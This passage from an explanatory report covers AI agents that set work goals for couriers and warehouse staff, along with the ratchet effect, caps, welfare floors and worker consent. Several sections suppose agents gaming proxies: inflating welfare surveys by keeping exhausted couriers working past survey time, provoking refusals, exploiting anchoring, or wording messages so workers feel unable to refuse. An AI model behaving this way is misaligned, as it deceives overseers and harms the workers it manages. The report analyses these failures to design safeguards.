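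Sales per salesperson rose by about 7%. This is the most striking result but also the least certain, because it comes from just over 500 salespeople in eight branches, and the margin of error extends from about 1% to 14%. The time saved is unlikely to explain all of the increase, since even at five minutes each, 29 queries would take less than two and a half hours a month. Gong and colleagues suggest that salespeople may also have used the assistant for better purposes, or no longer had to neglect customers at the end of the month to catch up on queries, but they cannot separate these explanations with their data. They also cannot determine whether the company would have done better with no target at all, because every branch introduced the original target at the same time.

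A learning agent rewarded for query counts would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the managers. They changed course because employees complained, but the usage data did not include complaints. In that data, the agent would have found 30% fewer queries with the target of 100 than with the target of 200, so it would have gone back to 200. Since hardly anyone exceeded the target by much, it might well have tried 250 next. Excluding exact repeats from the reward would have helped only until employees learned to rephrase their questions. Rewarding the agent for sales would have been better, but the company had individual sales figures for only about a tenth of the staff.

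### Why a good day can be costly

Workers can also adapt by doing less than they could. Under the ratchet effect, good performance raises future targets, which gives workers a reason to avoid performing too well.

Worker A from the earlier example shows how this happens. Without a goal, she completes 20 tasks a day and has a welfare of 100. Suppose she has no goal on the first day, and on the second day the agent sets her a goal four tasks above her first day's output.

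1. If she completes her usual 20 tasks on day one, her goal for day two is 24. She meets it, because falling short would feel worse than the extra effort, and her welfare that day is 96.
2. If she holds back and completes 18 tasks on day one, her welfare that day is 99. Her goal for day two is then 22, and meeting it also gives her a welfare of 99.
3. Holding back therefore costs her 1 on the first day and saves her 3 on the second.

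| | Day 1 tasks | Day 2 tasks | Total tasks | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goals | 20 | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| Goal on day 2, which she does not foresee | 20 | 24 | 44 | 196 |
| Goal on day 2, which she foresees | 18 | 22 | 40 | 198 |

If the worker foresees the target, the company gets the same 40 tasks as it would without one, and she is slightly worse off. She has no reason to hold back on the second day, but only because the example ends there. If she were given a new target every morning, she would have a reason to hold back every day.

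Tirole and Laffont (1988) analysed a two-period version in which the employer does not know the worker's ability. The employer sees only the first-period results, which depend on both ability and effort. It uses them to revise its estimate of the worker's ability and then offers new terms, which the worker can accept or refuse. A fast worker who shows her full speed will get terms designed for a fast worker, so she may do better by appearing slower.

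An agent that re-estimates each worker's ability every night recreates this situation without being programmed to punish good days, because it treats yesterday's output as evidence of what the worker can do and sets today's target accordingly. Even a fixed formula such as the percentile rule for step goals can have this effect, since one good day can raise the next goal. That is harmless for someone who wants to walk more, but a courier may see it as a penalty. The agent will also underestimate workers who hold back. If it tries a higher target to test whether they can do more, they have a reason to miss it.

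The solution is for the operator to commit in advance to how today's output will affect later targets, for instance by freezing the baseline. There is no such commitment if the agent can revise its policy every night. In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied what a party that can commit gains by learning about someone who knows they are being studied. In their model, a "leader" announces a policy for all future rounds, and a "follower" with private information chooses responses with those rounds in mind.

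A seller who repeatedly sets a price for a patient buyer cannot earn more by adjusting the price to the buyer's past choices than by keeping the best fixed price, because the buyer will refuse good offers to get better ones later. Albert and colleagues show that pricing is unusual in this respect. In randomly generated games between a leader (like the seller) and a follower (like the buyer), the probability that the leader benefits from learning from the follower's past choices approaches 1 as the number of possible kinds of follower grows.

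Goal setting could resemble either case. An agent that tries to get as much output as possible from a worker on flat pay is in much the same position as the seller, since it will use whatever it learns about her capacity against her. But if a worker stops earlier than he would like and wants help to continue, both sides gain when the agent estimates his ability correctly, so he has less reason to mislead it.

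#### Do workers really hold back?

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found that workers in a laboratory experiment held back their output substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, and hardly at all when there was. A courier who can easily switch to another app may therefore have less to fear from showing her full speed than one in a town with a single platform.

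The best field evidence comes from two experiments at a company whose warehouse workers fill customer orders, reported in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023). Workers earned a bonus that depended on their speed relative to a target rate. For a randomly chosen group, working faster now would raise later target rates. In the first experiment, with 1,294 new hires, this group was only 0.1% slower than the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, with 1,447 workers over ten months, the group was 1.0% slower. A model of fully rational workers predicted a slowdown of at least 5.5%. The workers did respond to money, as their output had risen by 12.5% when the company first added bonuses with fixed target rates to their hourly pay.

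Most of the warehouse workers apparently did not notice the ratchet. When Abeler and colleagues gave the same workforce an online task with a similar bonus scheme, only 19% mentioned the effect on later targets when asked to describe the best strategy. With a simpler version of the scheme, 44% mentioned it. Workers who recognised the effect online had held back more in the warehouse.

A small ratchet effect helps output but does not necessarily help workers. Worker A does most for the company, and ends up worst off, when she doesn't foresee that her output will raise her goal. Abeler and colleagues likewise estimate that the warehouse workers lost out by failing to respond. They add that if the company set its terms with this behaviour in mind, total gains would be higher and workers might share in them, though the company would have to choose to pass them on. The finding also suggests that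 operators have an incentive not to explain clearly how an agent sets targets, because workers who understand the rule may hold back.

Managers with targets of their own may have less reason to fear that a good year will make their next target harder. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found strong evidence that companies raised managers' targets after good performance. Yet managers tended to regard the next target as easier, the opposite of what the ratchet effect predicts, possibly because their prospects had improved by more than their targets had risen. If so, rising targets alone do not show that an agent is punishing good work. The operator would also have to ask workers whether the targets are getting harder to reach.

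### Tricks and strain in the warehouse

Workers who would be penalized for a low score have a reason to inflate their output instead of holding it back. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) examines how workers in Amazon's American warehouses deal with hourly rates. Over two years, Cheon followed three online communities run by workers and interviewed 16 members, each from a different warehouse, with between six months and five years of experience. According to posts in these communities, new workers who fetch items from shelves must pick just over 200 an hour, and the expected rate rises to 420 in peak season. Falling short can lead to discipline or dismissal. Handheld scanners record work in much the way a goal-setting agent would need, although the study does not describe an algorithm that learns a separate target for each person.

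Workers described many ways of raising their rate, which they called "tricks". When the system sent them on a slow route through the warehouse, some logged out of the scanner, waited five minutes while the system gave the route to somebody else, and logged back in to get a better one. One interviewee printed out barcodes for shelves and items and scanned them while standing in one place. Another, with ten copies of a book to store, scanned one copy and the shelf ten times and then put all ten away at once. Others used small gaps in the tracking to rest. A worker might ask a friend at the next station to scan an item for him every few minutes so that the system did not record him as idle.

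Tricks like these would mislead an agent that used scanner records to estimate ability. It would treat the ten quick scans as evidence that people can store books that fast. If it pooled data across workers, it would set targets that colleagues could reach only by using the same trick. Switching routes is worse for colleagues, because someone else has to take the slow route, which lowers that person's rate.

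Cheon and Erickson compare the tricks to the "work games" described by the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where people competed with themselves to beat piece-rate quotas. He found that the game made tedious work bearable and gave people a sense of control, but also drew them into working harder for the company. Most of the warehouse tricks fit this description, because workers accept the rate as the aim and find clever ways to reach it. Some also break rules quietly, for instance by resting on cases of water while keeping up their rate. A few refuse to take part, and hide in the restroom or use a false phone location to clock in before they arrive.

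The pressure wore other workers down. One said that "you always felt like your numbers were looming over your shoulder", and that a manager could treat 99.6% of the required rate as underperformance. Another disliked having her rate on the screen all day, where it changed constantly and was often wrong. The pressure also affected how people treated each other. A worker who helped run shifts admitted that on busy days she sometimes sent someone to pick items for ten hours and forgot even to say hello.

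Sixteen interviews cannot show how common any of this is. People who join online forums about their job may know more tricks than their colleagues. The study may also have missed the most exhausted workers, since some turned down an interview because they had no energy left to talk. The interviews still limit what one can conclude from Abeler and colleagues' warehouse experiments, which tested whether people slowed down to protect themselves from higher targets and were not designed to detect whether anyone scanned faster than they worked.

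## Building limits into the algorithm

An operator can limit a goal-setting agent by changing its reward, by restricting the goals it may choose, or by rejecting policies that treat some workers badly. The two workers from the earlier example show what each limit does. Worker A completes 20 tasks a day without a goal and at most 28 with one, while worker B completes 16 and at most 24. When a worker does extra work to meet a goal g, their welfare is

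100 − ¼(g − 20)²

so 20 tasks a day is best for both. If a worker falls short, each missing task costs another 4.

### Penalties for missed goals

The simplest change is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each task a worker falls short of the goal. In the example, a penalty of any size makes a goal of 40 worse for the agent than a goal of 28, because A completes 28 tasks either way. The agent then sets A a goal of 28 and B a goal of 24. Compared with a goal of 40, A's welfare rises from 36 to 84 and B's from 32 to 96. But A's welfare would be 100 with no goal, and the penalty does not prevent this remaining loss because it does not apply when a worker exhausts herself but meets the goal.

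The size of the penalty matters when the number of tasks a worker will complete varies from day to day. For the worker who will complete at most 24 tasks on a bad day, 28 on a normal day and 32 on a good one, raising the goal from 28 to 32 adds 1.3 tasks to her average output and 2.7 to her average shortfall. The agent stops at 28 only if the penalty for a missed task is more than half the reward for a completed one. If the penalty is more than twice the reward, the agent lowers the goal to 24, but no further however large the penalty, because she can complete 24 tasks even on a bad day.

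### Placing targets within reach

A designer can also rule out unreachable goals from the start. The 2026 thesis *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* shows how to do this when everyone sees the same targets. It uses a model that appeared in *Setting Fair Incentives to Maximize Improvement* (2022). In this model, each person has a current level and a limit on how far they can improve. They aim for the nearest target above their level if it is within that limit, and otherwise do not try.

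Suppose A and B behave this way and can each add up to 8 tasks. A single target of 24 raises A's output by 4 and B's by 8, a total of 12. A single target of 28 raises A's output by 8, but B can't reach it. Offering both targets gives 12 again, because A settles for 24. Offering targets of 20 and 24 lowers the total to 8, because B stops at 20.

The best targets always lie at somebody's current level or at the highest level somebody can reach, so there are at most two candidates per person. Each person considers only the first target above them, so an algorithm can pick the lowest target, count the improvement of the people who reach it, and then solve the smaller problem of placing targets above it.

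Shared targets can force a choice between groups of workers. Suppose everyone can improve by the same amount and there are at least as many targets as groups. The targets can then be placed so that each of g groups gets at least 1/(16g³) of the improvement it could have had with targets designed for it alone. For two groups, that is 1/128, and no method can guarantee more than half. If people differ in how far they can improve, there is no such guarantee, because a person who can improve only slightly needs a nearby target, and a more capable colleague who starts at the same level will stop there too.

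Private goals avoid these conflicts. The agent could give A a goal of 28 and B a goal of 24, but the missed-goal penalty produces the same goals, so they are just as bad for A. The thesis uses "social welfare" to mean total improvement, with no deduction for effort. In the example, adding the target of 20 lowers total improvement from 12 to 8, but raises B's welfare from 96 to 100 and leaves A's unchanged.

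### Charging the agent for effort

To prevent overwork, a designer can subtract a penalty for effort or fatigue from the agent's reward, much as the toothbrushing app does for frequent messages. Suppose the agent gains 1 per task and loses w times the burden of effort, which is ¼q² for q tasks. Its reward is then highest when a worker completes 2/w tasks. If w is 0.1, that is 20 tasks, which happens to be best for both workers. If w is 0.07, it is 28.6, more than either will do, so the penalty no longer protects them. Worker A also puts in the same effort with a goal of 28 as with a goal of 40, so a goal of 40 again does not lower the agent's reward unless the agent is also penalized for missed goals.

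Yu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Opportunistic Scheduling for Productive Laziness*, built a similar trade-off into a scheduler for online workers. It does not learn by trial. Instead, it calculates a Work-Rest Index for each worker at every time step:

Ψ = φ − (q + Q) × m × μ

Here q is the number of tasks waiting, m is the worker's mood on a scale from 0 to 1, and μ is the most tasks the worker can complete in one step. Q is a counter that rises by μ whenever the worker rests with tasks waiting, and falls as the worker completes tasks. The operator chooses φ, and a higher value means more rest. If Ψ is negative, the scheduler sets the number of tasks for the worker to complete. Otherwise it recommends rest.

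Suppose φ is 50, μ is 10 and eight tasks are waiting. At a mood of 0.5, Ψ is 10, so the worker rests. Q then rises to 10, Ψ falls to −40, and the scheduler calls for five tasks. At a mood of 0.1, the worker could rest five times before the scheduler called for any work. A bad mood thus delays work but doesn't excuse the worker from it, which also limits what anyone can gain by misreporting their mood.

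In simulations, workers who followed the index completed 89% as many tasks as workers who never rested while tasks were waiting, with 69% of the effort. The simulated workers' speed and quality ratings came from Alibaba data on 5,547 people, but their moods were random numbers. Yu and colleagues also assumed that output equals effort times mood times maximum speed, so by definition the same effort produces more in a better mood. Because rest had no effect on a worker's next mood, the saving in effort came entirely from moving work to times when moods were better.

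In the simulation, a rule that waited for a good mood let 29% of tasks expire, compared with 5.4% for the index. How much rest people would get depends on the operator, who sets φ. As φ rose from its lowest to its highest setting, effort fell from 92% to 53% of the maximum, and the share of tasks completed fell from 99% to 78%. But the simulation cannot show that real people would get more done or feel better, and Yu and colleagues left a test on a crowdsourcing platform to future work.

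Later work has modelled fatigue directly. In Banerjee's simulation, contractors who ask for a lighter load build up half the usual fatigue from a job. The algorithm uses the request as another predictor of success rather than as a limit on workload, which helps to explain why so many jobs went to contractors who had asked for a lighter load.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system that decides whether an AI model or a human expert should classify each image. The simulated expert warms up and then tires, with accuracy falling from 100% to 70% in one example. The system made fewer errors than methods that ignore fatigue. However, its reward is accuracy, which encourages sparing a tired expert only if fatigue makes the expert less accurate.

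### Capping the goal

A hard cap prevents the agent from setting high goals, even while experimenting. With a cap 25% above baseline output (what a worker produces when no goal is set), an agent rewarded for output sets A a goal of 25 and B a goal of 20. A's welfare is then 93.75 and B's is 100. The percentage is a compromise between the two workers. At 10%, A's welfare would rise to 99, but B's would fall to about 98.6, because a goal of 17.6 does less to correct his habit of stopping early.

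The cap fails if the operator keeps re-estimating the baseline from recent output. Once A has worked with a goal of 25, a single update raises her baseline to 25 and her cap to 31.25, which is more than she will ever do. The same update raises B's baseline to 20 and his cap to 25, one task above his maximum. The operator therefore has to freeze the baseline at its level before the agent started, or measure it again only in periods without goals.

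A frozen baseline goes out of date when a courier's district gains restaurants or she injures her knee. Remeasuring it during goal-free periods keeps it current but brings back the ratchet effect. If worker A completes 19 tasks a day instead of 20 while the operator is measuring, she loses 0.25 a day in welfare. Her cap then falls from 25 to 23.75, and she gains about 2.7 a day for as long as the lower cap applies.

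Basing the cap on a large group's average would remove most of that incentive, because one person hardly affects the average. In the example, a cap 25% above the average baseline of 18 is 22.5, which leaves both workers with a welfare of 98.4 and yields the same 45 tasks as the individual caps. But a shared cap protects slow workers less the further their own baselines are below the group's average.

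A cap on the goal also doesn't limit anything else the agent controls. If the agent can set deadlines, it could require the same 20 deliveries in fewer hours. An office worker may still neglect her phone calls to reach a capped goal for closed files. A daily cap is also the same whether a courier is on her first day at that level or her tenth in a row.

### Requiring rest

A rest rule deals with the build-up of fatigue, for instance by requiring a break after a set number of hours or a day without a goal after two demanding ones. Wang, Xiao and Mueller (2026), in *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics*, provide some evidence on how long breaks should be. Their participants did construction tasks of the kind found in factories that make building parts, some with a robot's help. They worked in two sessions of about an hour, each followed by rest, and repeatedly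 rated their physical and mental strain. During rest, strain after t minutes followed

a + be⁻ᵏᵗ

where a is the level it settles at, b is the amount that rest can remove, and k is the speed of recovery. For physical strain, k was about 0.19, which means that half of b was gone in under four minutes and 85% in ten. Mental strain fell slightly faster.

Physical recovery was slower after the second session, when k was 0.09 lower. If k falls from 0.19 to 0.10, removing half of b takes longer, about seven minutes, so breaks should get longer as the day goes on. People also differed so much that a standard break would be too short for some. The data are ratings of how hard the work felt over a few hours, so they can't be used to decide how many days off a courier needs or how to prevent injury.

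Rest can also depend on measured fatigue. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes a system that estimates fatigue from a worker's movements. When fatigue passes a safe limit, the system gives tasks to a robot until the worker has recovered. A simple limit on workload needs no sensors and would prevent some of the worst days. Zhang and colleagues cite the case of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 is typical.

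A courier has no robot to take over her deliveries, and if she is on piece rates, compulsory rest costs her money. A day without a goal avoids that loss, because she can still work as much as she likes. But it does not protect her from working long hours when she needs the pay.

### A floor under expected welfare

The operator can also set a minimum for welfare itself. This turns the agent's task into a constrained Markov decision process, in which it looks for the policy π that maximises

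E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ]

subject, for every worker i, to

E[(1/T) Σₜ wᵢₜ] ≥ Fᵢ

Here rₜ is the operator's reward on day t, wᵢₜ is worker i's estimated welfare that day, T is the number of days over which the operator averages it, and Fᵢ is the floor. E is the expected value under the policy. The constraint applies to each worker separately because an average over the workforce would let the agent offset harm to one worker with gains for another.

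An obvious floor is each worker's welfare without goals. For A, that is 100, so the agent can't set her a goal above 20. For B, it is 96, so the agent sets him a goal of 24, which leaves him no better off than with no goal. This floor prevents harm but lets the operator keep all the benefit of B's extra work. A floor of 99 gives both workers a goal of 22 and leaves B better off.

A self-adjusting penalty is a common way to solve such problems. The agent maximises output + λ × (welfare − floor). The multiplier λ rises while welfare is below the floor and falls while it is above. With a floor of 99 and λ at 0.25, the agent gives worker A a goal of 28. Her welfare is 84, so λ rises. When λ reaches 1, her goal is 22 and her welfare is 99, so λ stops changing.

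Zhang and colleagues use this method to keep the expert's share of the cases between two limits. With limits of 55% and 65%, for instance, the AI model handles about 40%. The lower limit forces the system to give the expert work, so workload limits are not always meant to benefit the worker.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should use constraints instead of fixed penalties whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. A fixed penalty sets how heavily violations count against the main objective, and the designer finds out only after training whether the requirement is met. In one of their examples, it took seven training runs to find a penalty that gave a neural network the target number of zero-valued parameters. In some problems, no fixed penalty works, because the best solution jumps from ignoring the requirement to overshooting it as the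 penalty increases.

Their argument about accountability matters most for workers. Outsiders can check and contest a stated level, and lowering it is a visible decision, whereas reducing a penalty can pass for technical tuning. Changing the effort weight from 0.1 to 0.07 looks minor in a configuration file, but in the example it removes A's protection completely.

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a system can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. If the agent learns on the job, the multiplier rises only after welfare has fallen below the floor, so some workers are harmed before the agent corrects the problem. A hard cap limits how bad that period can get. Because the floor applies to an average over T days, a long T also allows several miserable weeks if better ones follow.

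### Judging policies by the worst-off worker

Someone must choose a setting for most of these limits, and the best setting depends on whose results count. The table assumes that the agent sets the highest goal each limit allows.

| Limit | A's goal | A's welfare | B's goal | B's welfare | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goals | – | 100 | – | 96 | 36 |
| None, with goals of 40 | 40 | 36 | 40 | 32 | 52 |
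| Missed-goal penalty | 28 | 84 | 24 | 96 | 52 |
| Cap 25% above own baseline | 25 | 93.75 | 20 | 100 | 45 |
| Same cap after one update | 31.25 | 71 | 25 | 92 | 52 |
| Cap 25% above average baseline | 22.5 | 98.4 | 22.5 | 98.4 | 45 |
| Floor at welfare without goals | 20 | 100 | 24 | 96 | 44 |
| Floor of 99 | 22 | 99 | 22 | 99 | 44 |

The individual cap gives an average welfare of 96.9, compared with 98 when the workers have no goals. An operator that adopts it gets 25% more output. Only A is worse off than with no goal, while B is better off. The floor of 99 gives higher welfare both on average and for the worse-off worker, but the operator needs a good estimate of welfare to enforce it, whereas the cap requires only a count of tasks.

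When Trella and colleagues compared penalties for the toothbrushing app, the best setting for the average user was not always best for users at the 25th percentile. Those users did best without the part of the penalty meant for people who already brush well, because they seldom brushed well enough to trigger it. The team chose a middle value to balance the two groups.

An employer that copied this method but measured output instead of brushing would protect the wrong person, because under the individual cap A produces more than B but is worse off. The comparison has to use welfare, and even then a 25th percentile can hide severe harm to one worker in twenty. Choosing by the worst-off also only ranks the available policies, so if all of them overwork people, the chosen policy will too.

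### Can the agent game the limits as well?

Any welfare score is also a proxy, so the agent might exploit it just as it exploited output. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how strong optimisation can push a system outside the range in which a proxy tracks the real goal. For example, a survey might measure couriers' welfare well when the target is between 16 and 22 deliveries but be useless when it is 35.

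One reply is that a limit can work with a cruder measure than maximisation needs. An agent that maximises a welfare score keeps searching for higher scores, including ones that overstate workers' welfare, whereas an agent that only has to meet a minimum score gains no reward for exceeding it. A cap on the goals an agent can set needs no welfare score at all.

Theoretical work supports limiting how far an agent optimises and how capable it is. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that as an agent optimises a proxy, the true reward commonly rises and then falls. The paper derives a stopping point before the fall, though stopping there can sacrifice some true reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal defined by outcomes will cause a catastrophe,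 while limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. They have in mind far more powerful systems than one that picks a number between 14 and 22, but restricting an agent to a few options also limits its capabilities.

The reply is more convincing for caps on goals than for floors on measured welfare. An agent that maximises output subject to a welfare floor benefits from goals that make the measure overstate welfare. Suppose a platform surveys its couriers at eight in the evening and those still riding do not answer. Goals that keep the most exhausted couriers out past eight would raise both deliveries and the average survey score. A cap can rule out those goals regardless of the score.

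A floor is therefore safest when combined with a cap that limits the agent to goals for which someone has checked the survey against better evidence of how workers are doing. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a similar check for language models. Researchers train several models to maximise a proxy and find the point at which each model's results diverge from a more trusted measure. They then use the most conservative of these points as the limit for further training. An operator could do the same by raising the cap in small steps and stopping as soon as sick leave or resignations rise without a fall in survey scores.

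## Letting workers set, change or refuse their goals

Caps and floors depend on numbers the operator chooses. Another safeguard is to give workers a say over their goals, which could also help the agent learn whether a goal makes a worker better or worse off, something it cannot learn from output. Workers B and C from the earlier example respond to every goal in the same way, but a goal of 20 makes B better off and C worse off. If the app offered them that goal in advance and let them decline it, B would have a reason to accept and C to refuse.

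Operators can choose among four arrangements, which leave the agent different things to optimise.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the agent can still optimise | What a refusal should do to its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal | Operator | The goal itself | Count as an objection, not as a missed goal |
| Suggested goal | Worker | The suggestion and the information shown with it | Appear as a gap between the suggested and the adopted goal |
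| Negotiated goal | Worker, within limits | The opening proposal | Change the goal that the reward refers to |
| Self-set goal | Worker | When to ask, in which unit, and when to send reminders | Count as a day without a goal, not as a goal of zero |

### Goals the employer assigns

Assigned goals can get more effort out of people than goals they set themselves. In *Who Should Set the Goals*, Altan, Guney and Uler (2023) divided 168 participants in Turkey into workers and employers and paired them with a new partner in each of 14 rounds. Workers received 18 lira per round and chose an effort level of 0, 6, 12 or 18, which cost them 0, 1, 4 or 9 lira. The employer earned one lira per unit of output, which was effort plus a random number. The worker's pay did not depend on output or any goal.

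Goals averaged 23.1 when employers set them and 14.0 when workers set their own. Average effort was 8.0 with employers' goals, 5.5 with workers' own goals and 5.9 with no goal, though the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. Altan and colleagues attribute about a third of the advantage of employers' goals to their being higher and the rest to the employer having set them, although the evidence for this second effect is weak (p = 0.08). Effort fell when employers chose the highest possible goal, 36.

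These results favour assigned goals only from the employer's point of view. A worker who raises her effort from 6 to 12 loses 3 lira and earns the employer 6. Workers who set themselves low goals may therefore have been sensibly avoiding unpaid effort. Assigned goals also changed which emoji, ranging from angry to "bravo", employers sent after each round. Employers responded only to output when the worker had set the goal, but when they had set it themselves, they also sent harsher emojis the further output fell short of it.

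A courier assigned a target of 20 deliveries can object only by missing it, complaining or leaving. If the courier misses it, the agent's records don't show whether the courier was unable or unwilling to make the deliveries. An operator that makes the final decision on goals can still give workers a way to object, and store objections separately from missed goals.

### Suggestions the worker can change

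The best argument for suggesting goals is that some people underestimate what they can do. A Chapman University experiment released in August 2026 tested this. Participants first took a test of their ability at a task. One group then worked without a goal, another set its own goals, and a third received personalised suggested goals based on the test, which participants could accept or change.

Asking people to set a goal did not by itself raise output, because people without guidance chose cautious goals, well below those of people who saw a hint. The hints increased output and substantially reduced the time people spent on leisure during the task. Most of the gain came early, when people knew least about their own ability. The researchers suggest that a hint makes people more confident of success, so they set higher goals and work harder. If that is right, an agent should give hints mainly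 to new workers and stop once they know what they can do. But the participants were not necessarily better off, since they may have valued the breaks.

People may choose cautious goals even when they are confident. Bhargava and Hyde (2023), in *Partition at Your Own Risk*, studied 20,133 employees at 18 large North American firms who each chose one of three goals based on their past performance. Employees won prizes only if they reached their chosen goal. A typical menu offered $100 for 100 units, $300 for 110 and $600 for 120. Nearly half of the employees chose a lower goal than the one with the highest expected reward. Among those who reached at least the lowest goal, this caution cost an average of $139, or 46% of the potential reward. Yet employees tended to overestimate their chances of reaching the highest goal.

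Bhargava and Hyde suggest that people compare neighbouring goals and misjudge the difference between them. Suppose an employee has a 55% chance of reaching 110 units and a 40% chance of reaching 120. The higher goal is better because its expected reward is $240, compared with $165 for the lower one. The same odds mean that if she reaches 110, she has a 73% chance of also reaching 120, and the higher goal pays more on average as long as that chance is above 50%. In a hypothetical version of the choice, people who saw accurate odds as the chance of reaching the higher goal after reaching the lower one were 48% more likely to pick the best goal than people who saw the same information as a separate chance for each goal.

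The calculation counts only money, so some employees may have chosen lower goals to avoid extra work. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers presented the goals as lotteries that required no effort. Women chose the low goal 26% more often than men with nearly the same productivity, which explains just under half of a 22% gap in rewards. Letting workers choose their own goals can therefore increase inequality when money depends on the choice.

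These findings suggest that an agent could estimate the worker's chance of reaching each goal on a fixed menu, rather than choosing the goal for her. If it were rewarded for accurate forecasts, pushing her towards a higher goal would not increase its reward, and she would still get the information she lacked.

### Recording a refusal

*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), which concerns systems such as driver assistance and home thermostats, separates what a system recommends from what the person then does:

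a ~ P(· | r, x)

Here r is the recommendation, x is the situation, and a is the person's action, drawn from a probability distribution that depends on r and x. In goal setting, r would be the suggested goal and a the goal the worker adopts. The agent needs a record of both goals as well as the worker's output. For example, suppose it suggests 20 deliveries, and a courier changes the goal to 16 and makes 16. She would appear to have failed if the agent recorded only its suggestion, and it would have no sign that she disagreed if it recorded only the goal she adopted.

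Even with complete records, comparing days when a worker accepted a goal with days when she refused it can mislead. Suppose the agent suggests 18 deliveries a day to a courier for five days. She accepts on three dry days and makes 18 each day, then declines on two rainy days and makes 12 each day. The goal appears to add six deliveries a day, though the rain may explain the whole difference. Deleting the refused days also misleads, because it raises her recorded average from 15.6 to 18. An agent rewarded for that average would gain by provoking refusals on slow days. Randomly varying the suggestions helps here too, if the comparison includes every day, whether or not she accepted.

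An agent can also learn what a worker prefers from their refusals. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using doctors' overrides of an AI system's recommendations to correct the system. Some earlier systems instead learned a treatment policy from records and treated doctors' departures from it as errors. Under the proposal, a fall in overrides is a success if it happens because the recommendations have come to reflect the doctors' judgement.

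Workers can also refuse less often because they are tired of refusing or afraid to, so an operator should not reward the agent for a low refusal rate. An agent with that reward could suggest trivial goals or, if it also writes the messages, learn wording that makes workers uncomfortable refusing.

### Negotiating with a virtual coach

Dierikx, Albers and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboratively Setting Daily Step Goals with a Virtual Coach*, used reinforcement learning to choose the opening proposal in a negotiation. Their chatbot, Steph, asks users about their mood, sleep, free time, motivation and confidence. It calculates a step goal with the percentile rule of Adams and colleagues. The agent can only leave this goal unchanged or move it up or down by 200 or 400 steps. If the rule gives 3,000 steps, the largest increase produces a menu of 3,400, 3,500 and 3,600. The user can pick one of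 these or ask up to five times for a higher or lower goal, within a range of 2,000 to 10,000 steps.

The opening proposal matters because people tend to adjust from the first number they see, which is called anchoring. To collect training data, Dierikx and colleagues had Steph choose its adjustments at random for 117 people over up to five days. In 381 records, users rejected a proposed menu 100 times, so in at least 281 cases they accepted one of the first three numbers. Because the adjustments were random, these acceptances are weak evidence that the numbers suited them, though 400 steps is only a few minutes' walk.

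The trained policy ran only in simulation. Its average reward was 8.0% higher than that of a policy using all five adjustments equally, and 15.8% higher than that of the worst policy. After 20 simulated days, the share of people with high motivation, high confidence and a favourable day had risen from 12.5% to 36.5%, but the share for whom all three were low had also risen, from 12.5% to 15.7%. The data were also thin, so the researchers added 125 artificial records to fill gaps.

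Although users can negotiate the goal, they have no influence over the agent's reward, which is

1 − (G − steps)/G if the user walks G steps or fewer

1 − (steps − G)/2G if the user walks more

where G is the goal from the percentile rule, not the one the user agreed to. Suppose G is 5,000 and a user negotiates a goal of 4,000 and walks exactly that far. She has kept the agreement, but the agent receives 0.8 instead of 1, as if she had fallen short. This may be reasonable for people who joined a study to walk more. At work, it would mean that a courier could win every negotiation while the agent kept learning how to get her back to its own number. Using the agreed goal in the formula would fix that, although the agent could then do well by proposing whatever the worker would have done anyway. That would make the goal useless but not harmful.

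An agent could also exploit anchoring while still letting workers edit their goals. Suppose a courier would choose 16 deliveries on her own but settles halfway between 16 and the first number she sees. An agent rewarded for output would learn to suggest 24, and she would settle on 20. Asking for her number before showing a suggestion would reduce this effect. The difference between her first and final numbers would also measure how much the suggestion had moved her.

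### Goals workers choose for themselves

When workers set their own goals, the agent can still choose what kind of goal to ask for and when to send reminders. In Min and colleagues' experiment, food-delivery couriers set goals for either their number of orders or their total revenue. Both kinds of goal raised effort equally, but couriers reached fewer of their revenue goals because they set them too high. An agent that learned to ask for order goals could therefore spare couriers some disappointment without reducing their effort. It could also learn when to send reminders, since Abel and colleagues found that reminders sent too late had no effect on Rwandan advisers.

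The goals couriers choose are a poor guide to their ability. In Min and colleagues' model, the best goal for a courier can be anywhere from trivial to impossible, depending on how strongly she reacts to missing or beating it and how much self-control the work takes. An agent that raised every low goal would therefore sometimes override a sensible choice.

The evening before a shift, worker B would choose a goal of 20, but once at work he would rather stop at 16, so he might delete the goal. Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger, in *Self-Set Goals Are Effective Self-Regulation Tools*, tested whether this freedom makes goals pointless. Their participants, men on a generous piece rate, set a goal either a few days before an online task or just as it began. Goals set days ahead increased work even though participants could revise them later. Operators therefore don't need to lock workers into a goal for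 it to help.

Evidence is mixed on whether people do better with goals they choose themselves. *Advancements and challenges in methodological approaches for game-based health interventions*, a review, describes a trial with 500 adults from lower-income neighbourhoods in which a game-like programme increased physical activity most among people with self-chosen goals that took effect immediately. Lieder and colleagues found that people were more motivated by goals they had chosen themselves. But Su (2024), in *The Impact of Self-Chosen Goals and Commitment on Worker Performance*, found that self-chosen goals improved the performance of high-ability workers and worsened that of low-ability workers. Low-ability workers, who most need help, may therefore benefit least from being left to choose goals alone.

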